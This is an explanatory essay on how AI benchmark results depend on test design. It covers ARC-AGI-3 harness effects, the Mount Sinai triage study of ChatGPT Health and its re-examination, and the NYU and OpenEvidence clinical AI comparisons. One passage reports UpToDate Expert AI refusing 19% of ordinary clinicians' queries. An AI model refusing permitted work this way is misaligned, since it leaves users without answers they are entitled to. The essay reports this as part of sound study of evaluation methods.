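The headline comparison in that article had a separate fault. It compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the hidden ones. We can't tell which model this favoured, because the testing policy describes the public games as harder, yet Sol scored better on them than on the hidden ones in the official harness (13.3% against 7.8%).

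### Two scores for the same model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results, each from a different harness, and said it would do so from then on. The Standard harness is the same for every model and lets a model carry forward any visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which preserve hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize keeps both because the first shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the second shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

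The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", and 62.7% in the Standard harness with it set to the maximum. The adapter runs also cost less. On 96% of levels, Astra in the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who had completed the level. This baseline is less demanding than the one in the launch rules, which was the second-best player, but the comparison is fair with respect to memory because the people could use theirs too.

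Many reports then compared Astra's best score, 99.9%, with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The TNW article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW's own earlier coverage had also made. About 55 of the 92 points between the two scores remain when both models use the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from moving Astra to the adapter.

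TNW's title overcorrects, though. OpenAI had given Sol the same two kinds of memory in July, and Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games. The adapter doesn't solve anything on its own, and a better model gained more from it. This is the same interaction as in the invented example.

The main scores on the hidden games as of December 2026 are listed below. The Standard scores for the newer models come from Faisal, and the adapter scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* lists one score per model without a harness label, but its figures match Faisal's adapter scores.

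| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 in the adapter. The reversal is uncertain because the 2.3-point gap could easily be chance. ARC Prize runs each test once, so there are no margins of error, and GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points when only the reasoning effort changed.

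The Standard scores may be even noisier. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning, which is surprising enough to justify a second run. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the choice of harness changed the scores of three of these four models by about 30 points or more, and that most of the differences between models disappear when they use the adapter.

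The differences between models disappear partly because scores cannot go above 100%. In March, the leading models scored too close to zero for their order to mean much, and in December, with the adapter, they scored too close to 100%. To rank models, a tester needs an amount of help (or a difficulty of game) that keeps their scores well away from both limits.

### Identical conditions

A tester who runs both models in the same harness can conclude which one does better in that harness. If the harness is minimal and contains no advice about the task, the tester also learns something about what each model contributes by itself. A shared, minimal harness is therefore the natural choice for a researcher who wants to know whether models are getting better at handling new situations.

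The main objection to using the same harness for every model is that it can suit one model better than another. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so discarding it may lower their scores more than those of a model trained differently. A developer whose products always keep the reasoning can also fairly complain that its model was tested in a setup nobody uses.

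Identical harnesses don't equalise preparation either. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 1.5%. The improvement was far smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

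Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though Witness can't identify what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. No choice of harness would settle the question, because any such training happened before the test.

### Best effort for each

The other defensible design is to set up each model to do as well as it can. The result supports a claim about what skilled users can achieve with each model. This is usually the more useful claim for someone choosing a model for real work, since they can use the good settings too.

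But effort is hard to equalise. In the Pokémon case, two people with different ideas and different amounts of time built the harnesses, and nobody can say which model got the better engineer. A model's own developer also knows far more about its quirks than an outsider. A company that tunes its own model for a month and its competitor's for an afternoon can call this best effort for each, but the comparison is worth very little.

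Repeated attempts can also make a comparison unfair. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues ran each game once, used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They state this rule openly, and it's fine for demonstrating what their system can do. But comparing the results with those of a model that had one attempt is unfair, because keeping the best of several attempts inflates the score, as it did for Veo 3's best-of-ten results.

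Choosing between harnesses can also inflate a model's score. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good harnesses, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring harness will, on average, look about 9 points better than it is. To avoid this, a team can pick the harness on public games and report a single score on hidden ones.

A best-effort comparison also needs a limit on what the harness may contain. Otherwise, a programmer could write the solution into it. Chollet's distinction between general settings and custom-made harnesses is a good place to start, but some cases don't fit neatly into either category. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the same minimal harness that its customers use in their products. This harness is a general tool, but the model's developer didn't make it.

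Tools that a model writes for itself are also hard to classify. In one advanced set-up that ARC Prize tried, Astra could run code, and in a maze-like game with guards it wrote one program to solve the maze, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. The programs helped, but no human supplied the ideas behind them, so it seems right to credit the model. The result still can't be compared directly with the human scores, because the human testers couldn't run code.

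A larger budget also helps a model. ARC Prize's policy limits spending to $10,000 per run, but every published GPT-6 Astra run cost more than $17,000. If the limit applied to earlier models, some of them may have had fewer chances to finish.

### Which design to use

A full grid like the one in the invented example is often impossible, because a developer's memory features usually work only with that developer's models. A tester who can afford it should instead run each model several times in a shared harness and several times in its own best one. If the same model wins in both setups, the choice of harness probably didn't decide the result. If the order changes, neither ranking should be presented alone as the main result.

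Testers often cannot give a specialised tool and a general-purpose model identical conditions, because the specialised tool usually comes with its harness built in, and removing its database or search engine would remove much of what the customer pays for. The tester then has to make a claim about whole products, and the general-purpose model should have whatever web search and settings a sensible user would turn on. The choice of interface can also matter, since a medical chatbot may have different features in a browser than through a programming interface. If the tester wants to claim that the specialised tool contains a better model, the general-purpose model needs access to the same documents, because otherwise the tool's advantage may come from its database.

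## Does the test resemble what users actually do?

Tests often don't resemble what users do, and the mismatch can raise or lower a score. Most tests of medical chatbots send one complete, well-written message and score one reply. Real users leave things out, describe symptoms in their own words, and can answer the chatbot's questions. OpenAI and a group of hospital doctors disagreed publicly about this gap after ChatGPT Health, the health space inside ChatGPT, launched in January 2026.

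### The Mount Sinai test

Within days of ChatGPT Health's launch, doctors at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested how well it does triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), lead author Ashwin Ramaswamy wanted to know whether it would clearly tell a person with a real emergency to go to the emergency room.

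Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, started with 30 medical scenarios. They wrote each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results, which made 60 written cases, or vignettes. Three doctors independently chose the right level of urgency for each vignette:

- A: home care is enough
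- B: an appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: a medical visit in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: straight to the emergency department

For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. They then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, and by including or leaving out a misleading remark (such as a friend saying it's nothing serious) and an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance). They sent all 960 messages to ChatGPT Health, each in a new chat.

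Every message used the same template, which required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, a single letter and a confidence percentage, using only the information in the message. The template also ruled out a conversation: "If you would normally ask clarifying questions, still choose the best TRIAGE option".

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes, each with 16 variants. They were the only vignettes for which D, emergency care, was the single right answer.

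The four vignettes cover only two illnesses, each with and without test results. One patient has an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler haven't relieved. The other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. ChatGPT Health chose C in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses. It therefore missed the emergency in 88% of the asthma responses and 16% of the ketoacidosis responses, and the combined rate of 52% is far from both. The variants of a vignette also share the same medical facts, so we learn much less from them than we would from 16 different emergencies.

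Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta). ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Pooling these with the original four vignettes would have made the headline figure 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the cases were not a random sample of the emergencies people bring to it.

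### OpenAI's objection and the doctors' answer

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI argued that it built the product for conversations over several turns, in which patients answer follow-up questions, rather than for a verdict on a single message.

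In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a post by a member of OpenAI's health team, which had rerun the vignettes and let the model reply naturally. In over 80% of the worrying cases, the model asked for more context. Asking is often right, but this figure doesn't show how often the model would have told the patient to go to hospital once it had the answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had conceded in their paper that an answer limited to a letter can't capture the hedged advice an open conversation might produce. But they argued that if the product missed half of these emergencies with the clean clinical information in their vignettes, it was unlikely to do better with real users, who under-report their symptoms and misapply good advice.

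That is a sensible guess, but in a real conversation the patient's message gets worse and the chatbot can also ask questions to make up for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues used one template and didn't test other wordings, so their data can't show which effect is larger.

### The re-examination

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the template directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They report two studies with opposite results.

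Study 1 tested five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 17 new scenarios that language models wrote under a doctor's direction. Accuracy was 6.4 points higher when the models got a natural message and could answer freely than when they had to follow the Mount Sinai restrictions (about 70% against 64%).

They then took one asthma case and changed only the answer format, running each model 25 times per format. When required to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. The two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats.

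An early version of the paper contained only Study 1, and its title blamed the format rather than the models' capability. Study 2, added later, used the 60 original vignettes (without the 16 variants) and six models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite each vignette in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

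This gave two wordings and two forms of answer. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable level and, in brackets, how often they under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% (16.7%) | 80.6% (35.4%) |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% (20.8%) | 78.7% (50.0%) |

This time the fully natural format did worst, at 78.7% against 81.8% for the original prompt. A natural message that had to be answered with a lettered option did best. Free-text answers to a patient's message under-triaged 50% of the emergencies, almost the same as the Mount Sinai headline figure.

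### Why the result reversed

Unlike an answer given as a letter, a free-text answer has to be interpreted and converted into a letter before it can be scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingency advice.

That instruction matters a great deal for answers like the models', which typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges often had to choose between "within 24 to 48 hours" (C) and "emergency department now". Every free-text answer that counted as a missed emergency was same-day advice that a judge had marked as C. If the scale had accepted same-day care, the same advice would have produced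 a figure of zero instead of 50%.

Doctors disagreed about whether same-day care was good enough for the asthma patient. The Mount Sinai doctors, citing guidelines, had settled on D. The doctor who audited the judges for Study 2 didn't think D was the only defensible answer for someone who could still speak in full sentences. One auditor's opinion is weak grounds for overturning the label, but 28 of the 33 missed emergencies depend on that label.

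Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the scoring step the most important reason for the reversal. But scoring can't fully explain it, because judges also scored the free text in Study 1, where free text came out ahead. The cases must have mattered too. In the Study 1 format test, all five models plainly told the asthma patient to get emergency care, so the judges had no ambiguous advice to score as less urgent. But when the team gave GPT-5.2 the original asthma vignette without test results, it chose the emergency option under the full template and gave less urgent advice in free text.

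Study 1 also changed both the system prompt and the form of the answer in its main comparison, so the 6.4-point difference can't be attributed to either change alone. The 3-point drop in Study 2 was uneven across models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9 points in free text, while three of the six models stayed within a point of their original scores.

The companion study *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models as they worked on the same 60 vignettes. It used a technique that splits this activity into separate features, a few of which respond to medical content. These medical features were active while the model read the case, whichever form of answer it had to give, but inactive when it was about to pick a letter. A simple classifier could use the activity during reading to separate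 emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats.

The format therefore seems to affect how the model picks an answer, not how it reads the case. But the direction of the effect varied. With the patient's wording, free text raised the smaller Gemma 3 model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered the larger one's by 10.

### What is left of each side's case

OpenAI was right that the format of the test affects the result. But its defence implies that the product would look better in natural use, and Study 2 doesn't support that for the models it tested. Forcing the models to answer with a letter didn't create the asthma problem either. On the asthma vignette without test results, the six models mostly fell short of D in every format, and ChatGPT Health did so in 15 of 16 variants. ChatGPT Health's written explanations also suggest real misjudgement in some cases. One explanation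 mentioned an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then played it down.

The Mount Sinai figure isn't a stable rate, because it depends heavily on one illness, one disputed label and one way of answering. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain versions. But that comparison makes the product look better than it should, because the plain version of the asthma vignette without test results was the only one of 16 versions for which ChatGPT Health chose D.

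Study 2 also can't show whether a forced letter changes the advice or only its label, because the models wrote a fresh answer for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't retest ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. In January, the product ran on a version of GPT-5 mini that wasn't among their six models, and it has probably changed since then. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that in July OpenAI announced a dedicated space for medical records called Health in ChatGPT.

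One Mount Sinai finding has largely been left out of the argument. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal lab results. Both sets used the same answer format, so requiring the model to answer with a letter can't explain the difference. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner.

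### When the chatbot is allowed to ask

OpenAI's defence depends on the model asking for the information it needs before it gives advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests this with 500 cases in which a patient reveals the facts over one to three messages. The models reply to what the patient has said so far, and GPT-5.5 codes each reply as a request for information or a recommendation of home care, ordinary medical care or urgent care.

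For example, a user might write only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The cause could be a skipped meal or a stroke, so the right next step is to ask for more detail. ChatGPT-5.5 asked only at the end of a long reply, after telling the user to sip water and listing the symptoms that require an ambulance.

Hua and colleagues used most of the cases to develop the benchmark and tested 11 models on the remaining 123, with and without a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Even with the instruction, when asking was the right next step, it was the main action in only 33.5% of replies. OpenAI's 80% is not directly comparable because it counts replies that asked for context, whether or not that was their main action. The difference matters because a dizzy person may not read as far as a question in the last line.

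In CARE-Bench, the patient's next message is the same whatever the model asked, so the test still isn't a conversation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment in this field is a test over several turns with scripted patient answers. A script makes the test repeatable, but its writers have to guess what the models will ask.

The common alternative is to let another language model play the user. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran more than 5,000 turns in several languages, some with an adversarial simulated user, to test triage chatbots for low- and middle-income countries. Simulated users are cheap but not very lifelike. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that they are more polite than real people and ask more questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave the best simulator 76.0 on an index of realism, against 92.7 for humans.

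Testing a model with a cooperative simulated patient may give almost the same result as testing it with a written case. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models diagnosed cases about as accurately in a conversation as from a full written description, with differences of at most 6 points. They did markedly worse when the simulated patients had cognitive biases. Adding turns to a test therefore makes it only slightly more realistic if the patient still reports the case as plainly as a written description would.

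### When members of the public do the asking

In 2026, Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, and colleagues published a randomised trial called *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. Each participant had to say what the condition might be and what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would.

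When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The gap was smaller for identifying the right next step, because the models alone did so only 56.3% of the time. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) puts the figure for participants at 43%.

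Participants often left out important facts, and the models didn't reliably ask for them. Bean told Riddle that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model, whereas doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient wouldn't think to mention. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition slightly differently. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the model told that person to go to the emergency room. The other didn't use those words, and the model recommended taking aspirin and staying at home.

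The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two conversations out of three, but many participants then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. So about half of the loss happened after the model had named the condition, and a test that scores only the model's replies would miss that half. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, but these didn't predict where the real participants would fail.

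The trial supports the Mount Sinai doctors' suspicion that ordinary users get less out of a model than testers who give it a clean vignette, but it doesn't show how large the gap is today. OpenAI replied that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since addressed some of the concerns. That is plausible, since a newer model that asks better questions could get users to supply some of the missing facts. The participants were also acting out a scenario they had just read. Someone who is really ill knows more about the symptoms than a paragraph can convey, but may be too frightened or confused to describe them well.

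The same weakness appeared on everyday tasks before ChatGPT was released. In *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (2022), Moreno Casares, Loe and colleagues recruited 36 people to write prompts for GPT-3 and another 34 to do the same tasks unaided. The tasks were working out discounts, emailing a customer about the result of an investment, proposing a recipe from a list of ingredients, and writing a song for a two-year-old.

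Moreno Casares and colleagues wanted to count the user's effort as well as the quality of the answer. If we leave out the averaging over people and answers, the cost of doing n similar tasks alone is

n × (L + βG)

and the cost with a model is

αD + n × [L + γ(W + U) + δV]

L is the loss from a poor answer, on a scale from 0 (most useful) to 1 (useless), and G is the time a person needs to do the task alone. With a model, the user spends time devising a prompt (D), fitting it to each task (W), finding the answer in the output (U) and checking it (V). The Greek letters are weights. The user devises the prompt only once, so a model is more likely to be worth using for someone with fifty emails to write than for someone with one.

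Using GPT-3 mostly didn't help in this experiment. People took longer with it on the discounts, the email and the recipe, and there was no clear difference on the song. The average loss with GPT-3 was about twice as high for the discounts (0.61 against 0.31) and higher for the email (0.59 against 0.38). It was the same for the recipe and the song. A third of the email prompts didn't contain enough information for any model to do the task, much as people in Bean's trial left out symptoms.

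(The participants never got a second try, because the researchers collected all the prompts first and ran them later. Today's users can correct a bad answer in the next message, so the results say little about current chatbots. The list of costs is as relevant as ever.)

Having people use the models can lower some models' results more than others', so scores from tests without people may not show testers which model to choose. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 sessions in which people used four early models for five tasks, including crosswords and summaries. The model that did worst without people sometimes did as well as the others, or better, when people used it.

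### Which test fits which claim?

Sending a model one complete message tests the model alone. This suits claims about what a model can work out from a full description, and it is practical to repeat across many models and cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 vignettes and recorded 23 missed emergencies. The chatbot reported high confidence each time, which is a useful warning even though no patient was involved.

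Such tests can also show whether newer models still make the old mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, reports under-triage rates for high-risk respiratory cases of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure comes from 50 responses, so the 95% interval for ChatGPT-5.5 runs from about 3% to 19%. The cases also differ from Mount Sinai's, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show whether models have improved. Given the results of Study 2, anyone running such a test should try at least two answer formats and publish both results.

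OpenAI claims that its product asks questions before it advises, and testing that claim requires a conversation of several turns. Scripted answers are probably safest until simulated patients behave more like real ones. The tester should score the model's final advice and check whether a hurried reader would find it.

Testing whether people will make better or safer decisions with a chatbot requires human participants and a control group who do what they would otherwise have done. This applies to trained users too. Kucharski describes a study of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics, covering almost 1,500 patient visits, in which 99% of the recommendations agreed with local guidelines. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of the tool's suggested edits to their notes, and when they acted on suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than helpful ones.

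Ramaswamy originally asked whether a person in a real emergency would get a clear instruction to go to the emergency room. The Mount Sinai vignettes give some reason to worry that they might not, but a trial like Bean's with the current product would come much closer to answering the question.

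## Why did two 2026 studies of general and specialised medical AI disagree?

The two studies used different questions, raters, scoring and product versions, so nobody can be certain which difference reversed the result. But some explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

On 12 June 2026, a group led from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that three general-purpose models gave better medical answers than two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Soon afterwards, another group reported that OpenEvidence had beaten the general-purpose models. OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and is free for verified clinicians in the US. UpToDate Expert AI, which only the NYU group tested, is an assistant built on a subscription reference work for doctors.

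### The NYU study

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) was the first version of the NYU study, released before peer review. It used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, the test of health answers that OpenAI built with physicians. The general-purpose models scored higher than the clinical tools, but the only grader was an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and no doctor rated any answers.

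The published version tested newer models and added 100 real queries that clinicians had entered into the hospital's privacy-compliant version of GPT during routine care. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The final scores below for the two public tests come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and those for the real queries come from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

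| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, scored 3.27 on the real queries, about the same as the two specialised tools.

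On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500. The real queries are better evidence that the general-purpose models did better, because all twelve physicians ranked the three models above both specialised tools. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers (their agreement beyond chance was only 0.10 to 0.20), but three of them rated each answer, so each system's average is based on 300 ratings, which should reduce much of the noise.

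It is less clear what the specialised tools did wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was communication rather than knowledge, because its lowest score, 2.84, was for clarity. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so clarity probably explains only part of the gap. The physicians' written notes on low-scoring answers point the same way. They criticised OpenEvidence for disorganisation 13 times, for incompleteness 15 times, and for leaving out something important to safety 12 times. The three general-purpose models together had 10 safety omissions. (The notes were optional, and Vishwanath and colleagues sorted them into categories afterwards. The physicians' separate flags for harmful content showed no significant difference between the systems.)

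UpToDate's low score may partly reflect caution. It refused 19% of the queries, while OpenEvidence and the general-purpose models refused 1–3%. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest score, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.7, level with the general-purpose models. If they gave refusals a 2, those answers averaged about 3.4.

### What the reviewers objected to

The published version included the real queries because the reviewers and the editor had found the first version inadequate. One reviewer thought its flaws were too fundamental to fix by revision alone.

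That reviewer's main complaint was that the evaluation was circular, because OpenAI had made the benchmark (HealthBench), the grader and one of the top-scoring models. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This reduces the dependence on OpenAI, but all three graders were also among the models being tested. The change also shows how much HealthBench scores depend on the grading. OpenEvidence's score fell from 74.3 to 62.6 and UpToDate's from 75.2 to 61.3, although the answers seem to have been the same.

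The reviewers also worried about contamination, since MedQA and HealthBench are public. But the models fell into the same two tiers on the hospital's queries, which had never been public. Contamination therefore can't easily explain the whole gap, although it may have widened the gap on the public tests.

The difference in access had no comparable fix. Vishwanath and colleagues had typed the questions into the specialised tools' websites but reached the general-purpose models through programming interfaces. A website may add hidden instructions or limit the length of an answer. They replied that the specialised tools had no public programming interface. When the reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, they declined because layout and length are part of what a doctor gets from a product. That reason holds for claims about products, but not for claims about the models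 inside them.

Another objection was that free-form benchmark questions put OpenEvidence and UpToDate at a disadvantage because they are reference tools. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the test of its general-purpose product, ChatGPT Health. A second reviewer asked whether "communication quality" meant communicating with patients, whom OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't serve. Both objections largely don't apply to the real queries, because clinicians wrote them and the physicians rated how clear the answers were for clinicians.

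Vishwanath and colleagues also dropped their statistical comparison of specialised tools and general-purpose models as groups. Two tools and three models were too few to support it. They added "for particular tasks" to their conclusion that general-purpose models have an advantage.

The general-purpose models still had a real advantage on the public tests, because they answered in February 2026, while the specialised tools' answers dated from September and November 2025, and the field moves fast. This doesn't affect the real queries, which the specialised tools also answered in February. In the second round of review, the reviewer said that the physicians' ratings should be the primary evidence, and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed.

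### The companies' response

Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company accused the researchers of "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws".

OpenEvidence alleges that the researchers had a conflict of interest. It says they had asked for access to its programming interface so that they could build a competing product for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the group stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules require, and declined to comment further. The 2025 version disclosed that Oermann consulted for Google, which makes Gemini, but that is separate from OpenEvidence's allegation. If true, the allegation would show a motive for bias, but not that the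 results are wrong. The physicians didn't know which answers came from OpenEvidence, so a biased researcher would have had more influence over the choice of questions than over the physicians' judgements.

On method, OpenEvidence's co-founder Daniel Nadler stressed contamination, which is a fair criticism of the two public tests but not of the real queries. The criticism would also apply to the company's own publicity. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported in September that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, and contamination would make that score poor evidence for the product.

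UpToDate said the sample was limited and not reproducible, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The criticism about reproducibility is justified, because Vishwanath and colleagues published the scoring guide and some sample questions but not all 100 queries, so outsiders can't repeat the most important part of the study.

### The study that OpenEvidence won

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Many were short look-ups, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions through programming interfaces, and the general-purpose models could search the web.

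In each comparison, a practising physician from the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the names of the systems. The physician judged which was better, or whether they were about equal, on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. In the main analysis, they saw only the text of the answers. A smaller group also saw the citations.

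Feng and colleagues report the results as win differences:

win difference = (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

A system that always wins gets +100 points, one that always loses gets −100, and ties pull the figure towards zero. OpenEvidence won roughly 41% of its comparisons on accuracy, lost 17% and tied the rest, which gives a win difference of about 25. The exact results for accuracy were:

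| System | OpenEvidence users' questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

On its own users' questions, OpenEvidence also led on the other four dimensions, by 26 to 39 points. The published win rates imply that it was about 22 points ahead of Claude and Gemini on average, so its lead doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's poor result.

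A win difference measures how often physicians preferred an answer, not by how much, so a system that was slightly better every time would get +100. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" verdicts, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 9.6 points. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and it scored −23.2 on accuracy when its answer was shorter but +2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter, at +17.2.

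The physicians' judgements also have limits. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which isn't long to read two answers and judge them on five dimensions, let alone check facts. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions, which Feng and colleagues generously call moderate to high, and only 0.09 on verifiability.

OpenEvidence was also closely involved. It helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The invitations went out from 16 June, four days after the NYU study appeared. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Across both display formats, the lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may have added to the result but doesn't seem to have created it. (The others had still chosen to answer an email from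 OpenEvidence, so they may not have been typical either.)

None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Feng did the analysis without knowing which system was which, following a plan fixed in advance. The questions, answers and ratings are public, so OpenEvidence's critics can check them, but UpToDate and OpenEvidence can't check the NYU queries.

### Which differences could explain the reversal?

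| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | 100 from clinicians using a hospital's version of GPT | 620 from doctors using OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 physicians, with no known matching to specialty | 149 physicians, matched to specialty |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
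| Version of OpenEvidence | February 2026 for the real queries, September 2025 for the public tests | June 2026 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | Programming interface |
| Scoring of real questions | Each answer alone, 1 to 4, on four dimensions | Two answers side by side, on five dimensions |
| Interests | Senior researcher had consulted for Google; OpenEvidence alleges an undisclosed conflict | OpenEvidence helped plan the study, collected the data and paid the raters |

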